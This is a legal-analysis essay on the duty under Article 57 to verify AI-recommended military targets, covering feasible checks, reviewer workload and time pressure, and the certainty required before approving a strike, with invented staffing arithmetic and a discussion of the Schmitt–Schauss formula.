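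The study group adds factors that often favour more checking, such as how many civilians a mistake would endanger and whether staff have made errors with similar targets or sources before. It also considers a force more likely to mistake civilians for targets when it identifies targets mainly from "patterns of life", meaning their routine behaviour. A score based on phone habits and changes of address is evidence of this kind.

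A force may legitimately consider the risk to its own troops, but in the study group's view that risk does not automatically outweigh the risk to civilians. It will often be irrelevant for a reviewer at a desk, because opening a file or searching a map endangers no soldier unless troops under fire are waiting for the strike.

Scarce surveillance is another recognised reason to forgo a check. A commander may want to keep a drone for a later mission, use it on another target or avoid alerting the enemy. The US *Law of War Manual* also lists money as a reason, but the study group rejects it because financial arguments can be remote from the attack and easy to manipulate. A commander may save a scarce weapon for when it will be more useful, but may not leave it unused merely because it was expensive.

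The same distinction applies to reviewers. A headquarters may really have only four on the day of a strike, but if it still has four after a year of heavy use, the shortage increasingly reflects a decision about spending.

A lack of means can excuse a force from a particular check, but it does not make it lawful to attack an unverified target. The study group concludes that a force must not attack if it lacks the resources to confirm that the target is a military objective.

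### Two readings of "feasible"

These factors do not settle how to decide which checks are feasible. The accepted definition of "feasible" is "practicable or practically possible", taking into account humanitarian and military considerations, and it can be read in two ways.

On the practicability reading, staff must make a check if they can practically do it. If a drone is free and there is time to send it, they must send it, even if it will probably find nothing new. This reading gives weight to the word "everything" in Article 57 and is fairly easy to apply, since people can usually find out whether a drone was free.

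Wolf interprets the standard as requiring a check when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantages. The benefit is mainly the number of civilians the check would save from death or injury. The disadvantages include delay, staff time, risk to troops and real targets that escape. Wolf adds that a state can use these disadvantages to justify skipping a check only if the attack would meet the minimum standards of distinction and proportionality without it.

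The definition's wording gives Wolf some support. If the only issue were whether staff could carry out a check, there would be little reason to count humanitarian considerations, since the number of civilians at risk has no effect on whether a drone can fly. The practicability reading also sets no obvious limit on checks, because staff can nearly always make one more. Lubin quotes the legal scholar Peter Margulies, who argues that a feasible step must be more than "merely possible", or the burden on commanders would become excessive.

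The practicability reading can also be very permissive, depending on what makes a check impractical. The 2015 edition of the US *Law of War Manual* treated a precaution as unfeasible if the commander determined that it would risk mission failure or increase the risk to the commander's own forces. In Just Security's *DOD’s Unbalanced Stance on Precautions Against Harming Civilians*, the legal scholar Adil Haque objected that this passage gave military considerations automatic priority.

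Haque describes an insurgent leader asleep at home with his five young children. A missile would certainly kill all six, while a night raid would certainly kill only the leader, with a small chance that he would first try to attack one of the soldiers. In a second version, the small risk is that he escapes. Haque assumes for the sake of argument that the missile strike would be proportionate. Under the 2015 wording, the commander could choose the missile in both versions without weighing the children's deaths against the small risk. If the commander has to weigh them, the raid is the obvious choice.

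Haque also cites British doctrine, under which commanders may sometimes have to accept a higher risk to their own forces. He adds that the experts behind a Harvard manual on air and missile warfare agreed that attackers must accept some risks. The Pentagon later revised its manual, and Just Security's *Thoughts on Distinction and Proportionality* (2016) welcomed a "greatly expanded" section on precautions in the December 2016 version. The 2015 passage is therefore best treated as an example of how loosely "feasible" can be interpreted.

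Haque's scenarios concern the choice of weapon, but the readings also give different answers about verification:

| Situation | Strict practicability | 2015 US wording | Wolf's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst has ten free minutes to search public maps | Check | Check | Check |
| The only drone is protecting a patrol under fire, and a second look at a remote, well-documented ammunition dump would probably add nothing | Check, because the drone can physically go | No check | No check |
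| New images of a block of flats will take an hour, and there is a small chance that the target will leave | Check | No check | Check |

Wolf's answers are the most sensible in all three situations. His test becomes safer for civilians when combined with the study group's reading of Article 57. The group reads it as creating a presumption that attackers must take precautions, which they can rebut by showing that a precaution is not feasible. Anyone who wants to skip a check then has to identify its drawbacks and explain why they outweigh the likely benefit, while a reviewer can make the check without first proving it worthwhile.

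### An invented targeting cell

The following figures are invented. A targeting cell, the headquarters staff who check proposed targets, receives 100 nominations a day from a system, and ten of them are wrong. Four reviewers work ten hours each, for a total of 2,400 minutes a day. A five-minute check catches 60% of the errors. Checking every nomination takes 500 minutes. It removes six wrong targets, or one for every 83 minutes of work, and misses the other four.

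The cell could use some of the other 1,900 minutes for a further check. Suppose it spends 15 minutes looking for a second source on each of the 100 nominations, and this catches half of the remaining errors. The table compares the results with those for a better system that gets only one nomination in 100 wrong.

| Check | Minutes a day | Wrong targets removed if 10 in 100 are wrong | Wrong targets removed if 1 in 100 is wrong |
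|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute check | 500 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Second source | 1,500 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Both | 2,000 | 8 | 0.8 |

With the better system, the five-minute check takes 833 minutes for each wrong target it removes, and the search for a second source takes 7,500. Wolf makes the same point by comparing a system that gets two in ten targets wrong with one that gets one in 100 wrong. Halving the first system's errors brings a large humanitarian benefit and may justify considerable delay. The benefit is much smaller for the second system and may not justify it, depending on how much the delay harms the military operation.

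The better system still needs review, because the five-minute check would remove 18 wrong targets over thirty days. The cell also has enough time for both checks, so the practicability reading requires both whatever the error rate. Wolf's reading also requires both if the reviewers would otherwise be idle, because the checks would then have almost no downside. The readings diverge only if the reviewers' time has another use or the checks have another downside. At ten times the volume, for example, even the five-minute check would not fit into the day.

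Another drawback of a check is that it can reject lawful targets. Suppose the five-minute check rejects one in 20 of them. If ten of 100 daily nominations are wrong, the check removes six of those but also rejects four or five lawful targets. If only one is wrong, the check rejects about five lawful targets a day and removes an average of 0.6 wrong ones, or roughly eight lawful targets rejected for each wrong one removed. A commander applying Wolf's test might then keep the check but send rejected nominations to a more experienced analyst, who would recover some of the lawful targets.

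The cell also does not have to treat all 100 nominations alike, because a wrong target may be an empty shed or a house with a family in it. If 20 of the nominations are homes, looking for a second source on those alone takes 300 minutes and concentrates the effort where a mistake would probably kill the most people.

All this assumes that the cell knows its error rate. To estimate it, the cell could postpone the search for second sources and examine 30 randomly chosen nominations a day for an hour each, which would take 1,800 of the 1,900 spare minutes. If an hour is long enough to tell whether a nomination is correct, then after ten days and 300 files the cell should have found about 30 errors with the worse system and about three with the better one. That difference is large enough to guide later decisions about staffing and thresholds.

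### Weighing lives against delay

An obvious objection to Wolf's test is that civilian deaths and hours of delay have no common unit. If six people might die because nobody waited for a new image, how many minutes of delay would be justified to save them?

Lawyers have long raised this problem about proportionality, which compares civilian harm with military advantage. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (Vestner, 2024) collects several examples. The scholar Yoram Dinstein likens the task to comparing apples and oranges and calls it "an art, not science". The US manual states that the comparison often involves "unlike quantities and values".

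Wolf argues that his test differs from the proportionality test because it does not require a precaution's benefits and burdens to balance. But he accepts that someone has to consider two quantities and decide which prevails, so the objection applies to his test too.

The study group replies, about proportionality, that lawyers regularly balance unlike things. In human rights law, for example, they weigh public order against individual freedom. This shows that such decisions are possible, but the people making them may still disagree widely. A reviewer may also have only minutes to decide, whereas judges usually have months and written arguments.

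Many choices between checks do not require deciding how much time a life is worth. If two checks take equally long and one catches more errors, the cell should start with that one. If reviewers have spare time, there is little reason not to use it for another check. Sometimes the choice affects lives either way, as when a reviewer must decide which of two doubtful houses to spend the next hour on. A commander's other decisions also show how much delay the commander accepts for other reasons. A commander who regularly delays strikes by an hour to save a scarce missile cannot easily claim that an hour is too long to wait to find out whether a family is in the house.

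Some cases remain hard, such as a long delay that would probably save one civilian but might let an important commander escape. Wolf's test identifies what the decision-maker must consider in such cases but doesn't settle them, and two conscientious officers could reasonably disagree. The study group's presumption helps a little, because if the drawbacks and benefits of a check seem evenly matched, the officer should make it.

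Vestner expects AI to push armed forces towards fixed numerical thresholds for feasibility, because software needs precise parameters. He suggests that a force might treat a precaution as unfeasible if its chance of preventing civilian harm is below a set level, such as 20%, and it conflicts starkly with military constraints.

Such a rule would make decisions more consistent and easier to audit. But the benefit of a check also depends on how many people it could save. A check with a 15% chance of preventing a strike on a crowded shelter could save far more people than one with a 50% chance of sparing a lone driver. Whoever sets the threshold also makes the disputed value judgment in advance, and the software then applies it to every target. A force that uses such numbers should at least include how many people are at risk and record who chose the threshold and why.

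### Whether richer forces owe more

The international lawyer Kimberley Trapp has argued that greater resources bring greater responsibilities, and Quéguiner's reading of the verification duty supports this view. The study group accepts much of this but, like Quéguiner, finds no obligation to buy the most modern technology. A force also does not have to use its most precise equipment every time, but it must use what it has in the field if that is militarily sensible and would reduce harm to civilians.

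This arrangement may reward ignorance, since a state could limit its duties by buying fewer sensors. The study group's discussion of incentives suggests that few would, because commanders also want good information for military reasons, and a bomb that hits a civilian house is wasted. The temptation to go without is more serious for tools meant mainly to find a force's own errors, such as software that records how often approved targets turn out to be civilian. These tools bring less immediate military benefit, and their results can embarrass the people who commissioned them.

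A force may not attack on weaker evidence because it is poor or has lost its equipment. Blank (2025), in *The Law of Armed Conflict*, considers forces fighting "in the dark" because an enemy has jammed or disabled their technology, or because they have turned it off themselves. She stresses that the law applies regardless of capability. If jamming cuts off the drone feed, the force can no longer watch the house from above, but it still has a duty to verify who is inside.

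Having AI can also make more checks feasible. Software can compare each nomination with a no-strike list, look for records that contradict the nomination and alert the reviewer when the latest image is too old. Vestner describes American software that estimates how many non-combatants are in an area and infers what kind of people live there from the types of vehicles present. By the study group's reasoning, a force that has such tools and can use them without serious military disadvantage must use them to check its targets. If it uses AI to find targets, it cannot claim that searching the same data for signs of a mistake is impractical.

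How much protection checking software adds depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the software that proposes targets. Two programs trained on the same records may both mistake a phone repairman for a fighter, and their agreement may make the reviewer more confident without good reason. A force with plenty of computing power may therefore gain more from one analyst who can telephone a local contact than from a second model.

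AI can also free up staff. If software does in a minute what used to take an analyst an hour, the force can spend some of the saved time on verification. The force may instead use all of that time to produce more nominations, as long as the remaining checks satisfy Article 57. But if a reviewer then has no time to check a second source, that is partly because of how the headquarters chose to use the system.

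## When shortage of time excuses a shorter check

Under the accepted definition, the feasibility of a precaution depends on "all circumstances ruling at the time", including how long the attacker can wait. A check that an officer must make on a quiet day may not be feasible during a rocket attack. Few people would dispute this when the enemy causes the time pressure, but it is much more contentious when reviewers lack time because their own headquarters produces targets faster than they can check them.

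### How much checking different targets allow

The crew of a warship may have less than a minute to stop an incoming missile. They cannot order new imagery or look for a second source in that time, so an automatic gun such as the Phalanx fires according to its settings. But the crew can do much of the checking beforehand by finding out which civilian aircraft to expect, deciding what should count as a threat, and activating the gun only when an attack is likely. The lack of time excuses them from further checks during the attack but not from these preparations.

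A missile warning is a weaker reason to rush a check if the response could be catastrophic. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, discuss proposals to use AI to detect nuclear launches. A missile usually lands less than 30 minutes after launch, and supporters hope faster detection would give leaders more of that time to decide. Amoroso and colleagues reply that even a very accurate system could occasionally raise a false alarm. Officials would have to verify each alarm, which takes longer when they cannot see how the software reached its conclusion, and this could use up all the time the software saved.

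A fleeting target allows more checking than an incoming missile. Suppose a rocket launcher has just fired and will probably drive away within ten minutes. Staff can watch live video, search the no-strike list and ask a colleague to look at the vehicle, but they cannot wait two hours for a satellite image. If a drone operator saw the launcher fire, staff have little doubt about what it is and can spend most of the ten minutes looking for civilians nearby.

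If software has identified a car's passenger as an enemy commander from his phone, ten minutes may not be enough to check the identification. His leaving soon is not evidence that he is the commander. The staff may also have longer than they think, because if a drone can follow the car, they can keep checking until the drone loses sight of it.

A warehouse on a planned list will normally still be there tomorrow, so the staff need a specific reason to skip a check. An infantry assault that has to pass the warehouse at dawn could be such a reason. But the headquarters has probably known about the assault for days and could have checked the warehouse then.

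Some attacks on planned targets depend on a brief opportunity. Bo and Dorsey (2024), in *The 'Need' for Speed*, discuss +972 Magazine's report that Israeli forces used a tracking system called "Where's Daddy?" to attack people once they entered their family homes. An alert that a man has come home makes it urgent to confirm that he is there, since he may leave again, but not to establish whether he is a fighter, which staff could have checked at any time since the software proposed his name.

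### When the attacker creates the urgency

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish between time that is inherently scarce, as in a nuclear alert, and time that a force makes scarce by having people work at the pace of its software. Their example of the second is Gaza, where AI reportedly raised the number of proposed targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. One source told +972 Magazine that staff had no time to examine targets in depth and that what counted was the number they produced. Another source, quoted by Bo and Dorsey, said forces sometimes shelled the wide area around a phone signal "to save time, instead of doing a little more work" to locate the target.

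These accounts are anonymous and disputed, but the legal problem exists even if they are inaccurate, because any force with fast enough software could end up in the same position.

In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in Geneva that June, Human Rights Watch accepts that feasibility depends on context, including operational constraints, but argues that it is "not infinitely elastic". In its view, if a force's own choice of an AI-enabled method leaves less time for verification, the force cannot use that lack of time to excuse a failure to take feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch also wants states to keep the speed and scale of military AI "within the cognitive capacities of users", and calls for a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until states have adopted such safeguards.

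Human Rights Watch claims that self-imposed time pressure does not excuse a shorter check, but it cites no treaty clause or judgment for this. It cites Dorsey and Bo's *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), which examines how speed, cognitive bias and system errors can distort oversight. The claim is therefore an interpretation of Article 57 and not yet an established rule.

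Other rules of international law give some support to the view that an attacker cannot rely on a shortage of time it caused. For example, a state cannot plead force majeure if its own conduct caused the situation. The comparison is imperfect because force majeure excuses a state for failing to do what it owed, whereas feasibility determines what an attacker owes. A government could accept the rule on force majeure and still argue that "circumstances ruling at the time" means all of them, whoever caused them.

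Human Rights Watch's position also needs a limit, because attackers nearly always choose when to attack and often want to move fast. A force that strikes 300 air-defence sites in one night creates its own time pressure, but it has a good military reason to do so, because the enemy would move or hide the remaining equipment after the first strikes. It can also check most of the sites in the preceding weeks and use the last hours to look for changes. The objection is much stronger against a force that could have checked earlier or attacked later with little disadvantage, and did neither.

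### The case for slowing down

Bo and Dorsey question whether forces need to act so fast. Military planners often describe combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop, and aim to complete it faster than the enemy. Bo and Dorsey cite critics who say the model was designed for specific tactical settings such as air-to-air combat and does not suit fighting in cities. An officer reviewing a file on a block of flats is rarely in the position of a fighter pilot, who may be shot down for hesitating.

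Bo and Dorsey also argue that a high volume of recommendations can make human judgment "impossible or, de facto, meaningless", even if a person formally approves every target. They expect more proposed targets to lead to more strikes, partly because people tend to prefer acting to waiting, even when waiting would be better. Time pressure also makes people more likely to defer to a machine.

The ICRC has made a similar case. Bo and Dorsey draw on *Algorithms of war* (2023), in which Stewart and Hinds, the ICRC's military adviser and one of its legal advisers, recommend "tactical patience" because waiting lets a force see more, understand more and develop more options. An hour's wait might reveal children going in and out of a house, or give the commander the chance to strike a fighter on an empty road. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024) adds that the drive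 for faster decisions leaves people little time to cross-check or challenge the software's output. Someone might then attack because of that output without assessing whether the attack is lawful.

### The case for speed

Armed forces have good reasons to want faster decisions. If a rocket crew is firing at a town, each minute spent on another check may let the crew fire again. Delay can also endanger civilians near the target, because a launcher in an open field may be in a village half an hour later, where a strike would kill more people. If the enemy also uses AI to find targets, the slower side may lose its artillery before it can fire.

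American officials regard AI's military advantage as proven. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress that the US campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was demonstrating the power of AI-enabled warfare. He said the question now was how to extend it to more than three million users. Good Morning America (2026) reported that Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, included targeting cycles among the areas where AI gives an advantage. Critics accept part of this case. *Hands on the Trigger*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), calls the case for AI-enabled autonomy serious because software can process information at a speed and scale that no human team can match. It also warns that shorter decision windows can turn oversight into rubber-stamping.

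These arguments justify speed for particular targets, such as a launcher that is firing. They are weak for a warehouse that has stood in the same place for years, because staff can take longer to check it even if the enemy moves its launchers every ten minutes. A force can also speed up one part of the process without speeding up the rest. If a launcher stays in place for 30 minutes and software finds it in one minute instead of the 20 that analysts needed, the reviewer has 29 minutes to check it instead of ten.

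### Testimony to Congress in September 2026

Members of Congress heard evidence about these risks on 16 September 2026 at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions.

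The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. At least two of these organisations had already taken sides. Human Rights Watch had called for its moratorium, and Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) had urged companies and states to stop providing AI systems for military "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The warning is expert opinion, not measurement, but simple arithmetic shows how approval can lose its value as volume rises.

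### The invented cell at ten times the volume

Suppose the invented targeting cell now receives 1,000 nominations a day, of which 100 are wrong. It still has four reviewers with 2,400 minutes between them, and the five-minute check still catches 60% of errors. Checking everything would take 5,000 minutes, so the reviewers check only 480 nominations. About 48 of these are wrong, and the reviewers catch 29 and miss 19. The other 520 include about 52 wrong targets. If the cell approves those 520 unread, about 71 wrong targets pass each day, compared with 40 if the reviewers had checked everything.

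At the old volume of 100 nominations, the same check let four wrong targets through. Ten times the volume produces about 18 times as many wrongly approved targets, even though the software is no less accurate and each check is as good as before.

The cell could use its time differently. The table leaves aside the lawful targets that a check rejects by mistake.

| What the cell does | Lawful targets approved a day | Wrong targets approved a day |
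|---|---|---|
| Four reviewers check 480 and approve the rest unread | 900 | 71 |
| Four reviewers spend 2.4 minutes on each nomination | 900 | 71, if they catch errors in proportion to the time spent |
| Nine reviewers spend five minutes on each nomination | 900 | 40 |
| Four reviewers check 480 and hold back the rest | 432 | 19 |
| Four reviewers check 120, including for a second source, and hold back the rest | 108 | 2 |

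Holding back 520 nominations a day would avoid 52 wrong targets but give up 468 lawful ones, and Wolf's test allows a commander to count that loss as a military disadvantage. But five more reviewers would let the force keep all the lawful targets and remove 31 more of the wrong ones. A force with the resources to attack hundreds of targets a day would struggle to argue that it could not provide those reviewers.

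The commander may still have only four reviewers on a given day. They could start with targets that will soon disappear and leave the warehouses for later. This works for a short surge but not for a permanent overload, because the backlog would grow by 520 a day and reach 3,640 after a week. By then, some of the information would be out of date. With a permanent overload, the headquarters would have to raise the score threshold, find more staff or accept that it will never use many of the nominations.

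The shortage may also be smaller than it looks, since a force only has to check the targets it intends to attack. If its aircraft can strike 300 targets a day, the reviewers need to check about 320 nominations to approve that many. This takes 1,600 minutes and leaves 800 to look more closely at the most doubtful ones. One should therefore ask how many strikes the force can carry out before accepting that reviewers have no time.

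### Whether the law limits volume

Article 57 sets no maximum number of targets. Even Amoroso and colleagues, who conclude that the reported practice in Gaza violated the duty to take precautions, accept that a huge increase in proposed targets does not in itself break any rule. A limit on the number would have to come from another duty.

The duty to verify each target already provides a partial limit, because the cell may not approve 520 nominations unread. But the cell could spend 2.4 minutes on each nomination and claim that nothing more was feasible. Anyone who examined only one strike would see that the reviewer had used all the time available, and might conclude that the reviewer had complied with the law, but would miss the decision that left only 2.4 minutes for the check.

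The planners' duties offer the best answer. Article 57 covers those who "plan or decide upon an attack", and each must be judged as of the time they made their decision. The reviewer decides with hundreds of files waiting. The commander who set the volume may have decided a week earlier, when it was still possible to raise the threshold, assign more reviewers or hold back targets that could wait. If any of these steps was feasible and its benefit to civilians outweighed its military cost, the commander should have taken it, even if the reviewer later did everything possible.

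A commander who decides that the cell will send 1,000 targets forward tomorrow is planning tomorrow's attacks and knows how many people will check them. One could object that setting a daily volume is not planning "an attack", because nobody has chosen a target yet. That objection has some force when a ministry buys software in peacetime, but much less here. The verification clause also refers to "the objectives to be attacked". The plural fits a duty covering a whole batch, although the drafters probably were not thinking of this problem.

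The duty of constant care avoids this objection because it applies to all military operations. A headquarters that produces targets for a campaign is taking part in a military operation, whether or not it has planned a particular strike. Bo and Dorsey rely on this duty when they argue that a process designed to generate as many targets as possible is hard to reconcile with sparing civilians. However, the duty is vague. It supports a complaint against a commander who ignored the reviewers' workload altogether, but it does not establish whether five minutes per target is enough. It therefore works better as support for the planners' duties than as a separate limit.

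A further basis is Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions, which requires states to "respect and ensure respect" for the Conventions. In Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026), the legal scholar Marco Roscini argues that this duty affects how states design, test, acquire and deploy military AI. On that view, before buying a system, a state should consider how many people it will need to review the output. The United States and Israel are parties to the Conventions but not to Additional Protocol I. However, a critic could dispute how far common Article 1 helps, because it refers to the Conventions, while the detailed rules on targeting are in the Protocol and customary law.

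Legislators could also limit volume indirectly. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026 would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets using a non-AI source. If this took 15 minutes per target, the cell's four reviewers could verify only 160 targets a day, and the cell would need 25 reviewers to verify all 1,000. The headquarters could still choose its volume, but it would have to provide enough reviewers.

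Extra time will not reveal every mistake. Anna Rosalie Greipl writes in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) that time requirements may help reviewers engage critically with a system's output but are unlikely to be sufficient. Software that detects threatening movements may flag a civilian with a disability because he walks differently from the people in its training data. A reviewer who also mistakes his walk for a sign of threat could watch the video for an hour and still approve him as a target.

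## How certain the reviewer must be before approving

Suppose a reviewer has made every feasible check on a man whom software has recommended as a target. A second source partly supports the recommendation, and the reviewer thinks the man is probably a fighter. The reviewer has made the effort that Article 57 requires, but the article does not specify how much remaining doubt should lead the reviewer to refuse.

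### The rules on doubt

Two other articles of the Protocol deal with doubt. Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Under Article 52(3), an attacker in doubt about an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a place of worship, house or school, must presume that it is not contributing to military action. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, consider it self-evident that doubt can also rule out attacks on other objects.

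Under these rules, the reviewer must reject the recommendation if there is too little evidence that the man is a fighter, even without proof that he is a civilian.

But neither article defines doubt. If any doubt at all were enough to bar an attack, hardly any attack would be lawful, and Schmitt and Schauss argue that states have never fought on that basis. The conference considered two proposals for more specific wording but adopted neither. Australia proposed that the presumption last until someone had "otherwise established" the person's status. Belgium and Britain proposed that it last until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act.

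Commentators agree more on a lower limit. Michael Bothe, Karl Josef Partsch and Waldemar Solf, who took part in the conference, wrote in their commentary that attackers must act honestly on the available information and not on "mere speculation". Schmitt and Schauss find no opposition to this minimum. Quéguiner holds that an attack on mere suspicion automatically violates the principle of distinction. Sari notes that under the US manual, being a male of military age is not enough. Checking that the person was male, as reviewers reportedly did for Lavender, therefore added almost nothing to the score.

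The ban on speculation is easy to satisfy, because evidence can be real and still leave a person more likely to be a civilian than a fighter. For example, a man's membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant is a fact, but most of the group's members may be civilians. The rules on doubt add protection by requiring the reviewer to refuse approval if the evidence is real but too weak.

The 2015 edition of the US Law of War Manual said that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. The Pentagon reversed this position in July 2023 and added a subsection on feasible precautions to verify targets, according to Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. They may attack despite "some doubt" if they decide in good faith,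 take feasible precautions to verify the target and meet their other duties to reduce harm to civilians.

Michael Schmitt welcomed the change in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), but acknowledged a concern among colleagues that the word "presumption" could make troops overly cautious. Some extra caution may be useful when reviewing AI recommendations. When software has rated most of a city's residents and produced a list of supposed fighters, a reviewer can easily start looking for reasons to take someone off the list, but the presumption requires looking for reasons to keep that person on it.

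### The thresholds that states and the ICRC have stated

Sari collects several attempts to describe how much certainty an attacker needs:

| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary of 1987 | Even "slight doubt" requires the attacker to seek more information |
| United Kingdom | The person gets the benefit of the doubt only if there is "substantial doubt" |
| Norway | It must be more likely than not that the target is lawful |
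| France and Spain | The attacker needs "reasonable certainty" |
| United States | The attacker must honestly believe, in good faith and on more than "mere speculation", that the target is lawful |

The ICRC's standard mainly concerns effort. It requires the attacker to seek more information but does not settle what to do when none is available. It looks the strictest of the standards, and critics reject it as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete. But for a reviewer at a desk with an hour to spare, slight doubt is a workable reason to check again.

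Under the British standard, the rule on doubt does not override a commander's duty to protect troops or "preserve the military situation". Schmitt and Schauss conclude that whether doubt is substantial therefore depends partly on military factors. The same doubt might stop a planned strike on a house but not stop soldiers from returning fire when they believe someone inside is shooting at them.

Only Norway's standard translates easily into a number, a probability above 50%. On its own, it is quite permissive. A force that attacked 100 people, each with a 51% chance of being a fighter, should expect 49 of them to be civilians.

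"Reasonable certainty" is more demanding, though nobody has defined it as a percentage. France requires it when staff analyse the target and again before any engagement. US rules of engagement in Afghanistan and Iraq used the same phrase. In 2013, the White House set a stricter standard, "near certainty", for counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones. Schmitt and Schauss regard such American standards as policy that can exceed what the law requires, so a government could relax them without changing the law.

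### What two courts required

In *Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. Government of Israel* (2006), the Supreme Court of Israel ruled on the army's policy of killing members of armed groups in the West Bank and Gaza. According to the petitioners' figures, recorded in Barak's lead judgment, the strikes had killed close to 300 members of these groups and about 150 civilians near them by the end of 2005. The government asked the court to recognise a third category of "unlawful combatants", whom it could attack at any time. The court found no sufficient basis for this in existing law. It treated the members as civilians, who lose their protection only for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities.

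The army therefore had to show that an exception applied to each person it wanted to kill. The court's first condition was "well based, strong" information, in the words of JURIST's *Israel high court rules some targeted killings legal* (2006). According to Sari, the court required thoroughly verified information about the person's identity and activity, and called the army's burden "heavy".

The court's words do not correspond to any percentage, but they show what a score might lack. A high score for membership of an armed group is at best indirect evidence of what a man has been doing. Even a high score has not been thoroughly verified if nobody has checked the data behind it.

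Judges in The Hague used more general wording in the 2019 appeal of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime leader of the Bosnian Serbs. They asked whether the attackers could reasonably have believed, in their circumstances and with the information they had, that the target was a legitimate military objective, and suggested measuring this against a "reasonable commander". The test appears in IRMCT's *Principle of distinction in the law of armed conflicts*, a digest from the body that completes the work of the UN tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda.

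This was a criminal case, and a criminal court convicts only if the prosecution proves guilt, so some attacks that a careful reviewer should have stopped will not lead to a conviction. The test therefore helps a court more than it helps an officer who has to decide whether 80% is enough.

### A threshold that depends on the target

Schmitt and Schauss think it is a mistake to look for one fixed level of certainty. In their view, the more valuable a target is, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept. They express this as a formula, under which an attack is lawful if

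V_DE × P_DE > V_UH × P_UH

V_DE is the value of the effect the attacker wants, such as disrupting the enemy's command, and P_DE is the probability of achieving it. V_UH is the weight given to the harm that would follow if the target turned out to be civilian, and P_UH is the probability of that harm. The two probabilities have components of their own:

- P_DE = P_TI × P_KD × N_KD
- P_UH = P_TM × P_KD

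P_TI is the probability that the attacker has identified the target correctly, and P_TM the probability of a misidentification. P_KD is the probability that the strike kills or destroys what it is aimed at. N_KD reflects how closely the death or damage is linked to the desired effect. If an armed group can replace its leader within days, N_KD may be low.

A simplified version shows what certainty the formula demands. Suppose the strike is equally likely to kill the person whoever he is, so that P_KD is the same on both sides and cancels out. If p is the probability of a correct identification, the attack passes when

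p > V_UH / (V_UH + N_KD × V_DE)

The result depends on how the harm of a mistake compares with the benefit of a correct strike (N_KD × V_DE). The ratios below are invented.

| Harm of a mistake compared with benefit of a correct strike | Certainty required |
|---|---|
| Nine times as great | More than 90% |
| Four times as great | More than 80% |
| Equal | More than 50% |
| A quarter as great | More than 20% |

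If a family is in the house, a mistake would do more harm, so the attacker needs more certainty. If the target is an important commander, the attacker needs less. Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying the formula mechanically, because nobody can measure these values exactly. They offer it as a way of thinking and leave it to the attacking commanders to decide when they are certain enough.

The idea that the required certainty should vary with the circumstances has considerable support. Under ICRC guidance from 2009, it depends on the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm that a wrong decision could cause to the attacker's forces or to protected people. The 2023 US manual, as quoted by Articles of War, has a similar list that expressly includes the expected military advantage. Sari also thinks it is a mistake to look for a fixed threshold.

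If the target seems valuable enough, the formula permits an attack on a man who has nearly an 80% chance of being a civilian, as the last row of the table shows. That is very hard to reconcile with a rule that people in doubtful cases count as civilians. The ban on speculation would not necessarily prevent such an attack, because there may be real evidence behind the roughly 20% chance that he is not a civilian.

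Adil Haque, who criticised the Pentagon's 2015 wording on precautions, also lets the required certainty vary, but sets a minimum. As Schmitt and Schauss describe his view, the evidence that someone is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that he is not, and must be reliable enough to justify a belief. Above that minimum, the required certainty rises quickly as the target's military value falls, because Haque thinks killing an innocent person is worse than failing to stop someone who may kill one. A reasonable belief might be enough to attack an insurgent leader if waiting is not feasible, while attacking a member who does only minor office work might require near-certainty.

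Geoffrey Corn, another legal scholar, borrows a scale from American constitutional law on police searches. He would require only reasonable suspicion for obvious enemy targets such as military equipment, probable cause for objects that are normally civilian, and a preponderance of the evidence for civilians believed to be taking part in hostilities. For unconventional targets away from active fighting, he proposes something like clear and convincing proof.

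Schmitt and Schauss reply that their approach is closer to existing law and that Haque brings in ideas from outside it. But one can defend a minimum level of certainty without Haque's moral philosophy. If a person is more likely than not to be a civilian, there is almost certainly doubt about his status in the sense of Article 50.

Another objection is that the formula treats distinction too much like proportionality. Schmitt and Schauss rely on the comparison because both rules weigh harm against military advantage. But proportionality concerns people near a lawful target, and no military advantage permits an attacker to target civilians. They could answer that an attacker who makes an honest mistake is not deliberately targeting a civilian, and that every attack carries some risk of a mistake. This is a fair answer when the risk is small, but a poor one when a mistake is more likely than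 not.

When AI recommends a target, its estimate of the target's value may come from the same data as its identification. Suppose the software merges the phone repairman's records with those of a senior commander. The error makes him look like a fighter, and one important enough to kill on weaker evidence. A reviewer should therefore confirm a target's rank from a separate source before letting that rank justify more doubt about the identification.

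### What a machine's score means

A score of 90 out of 100 may mean only that someone resembles known fighters more than a person with a score of 80 does, not that there is a 90% chance he is a fighter. To turn scores into probabilities, a force has to examine a sample of people with each score and count how many were fighters.

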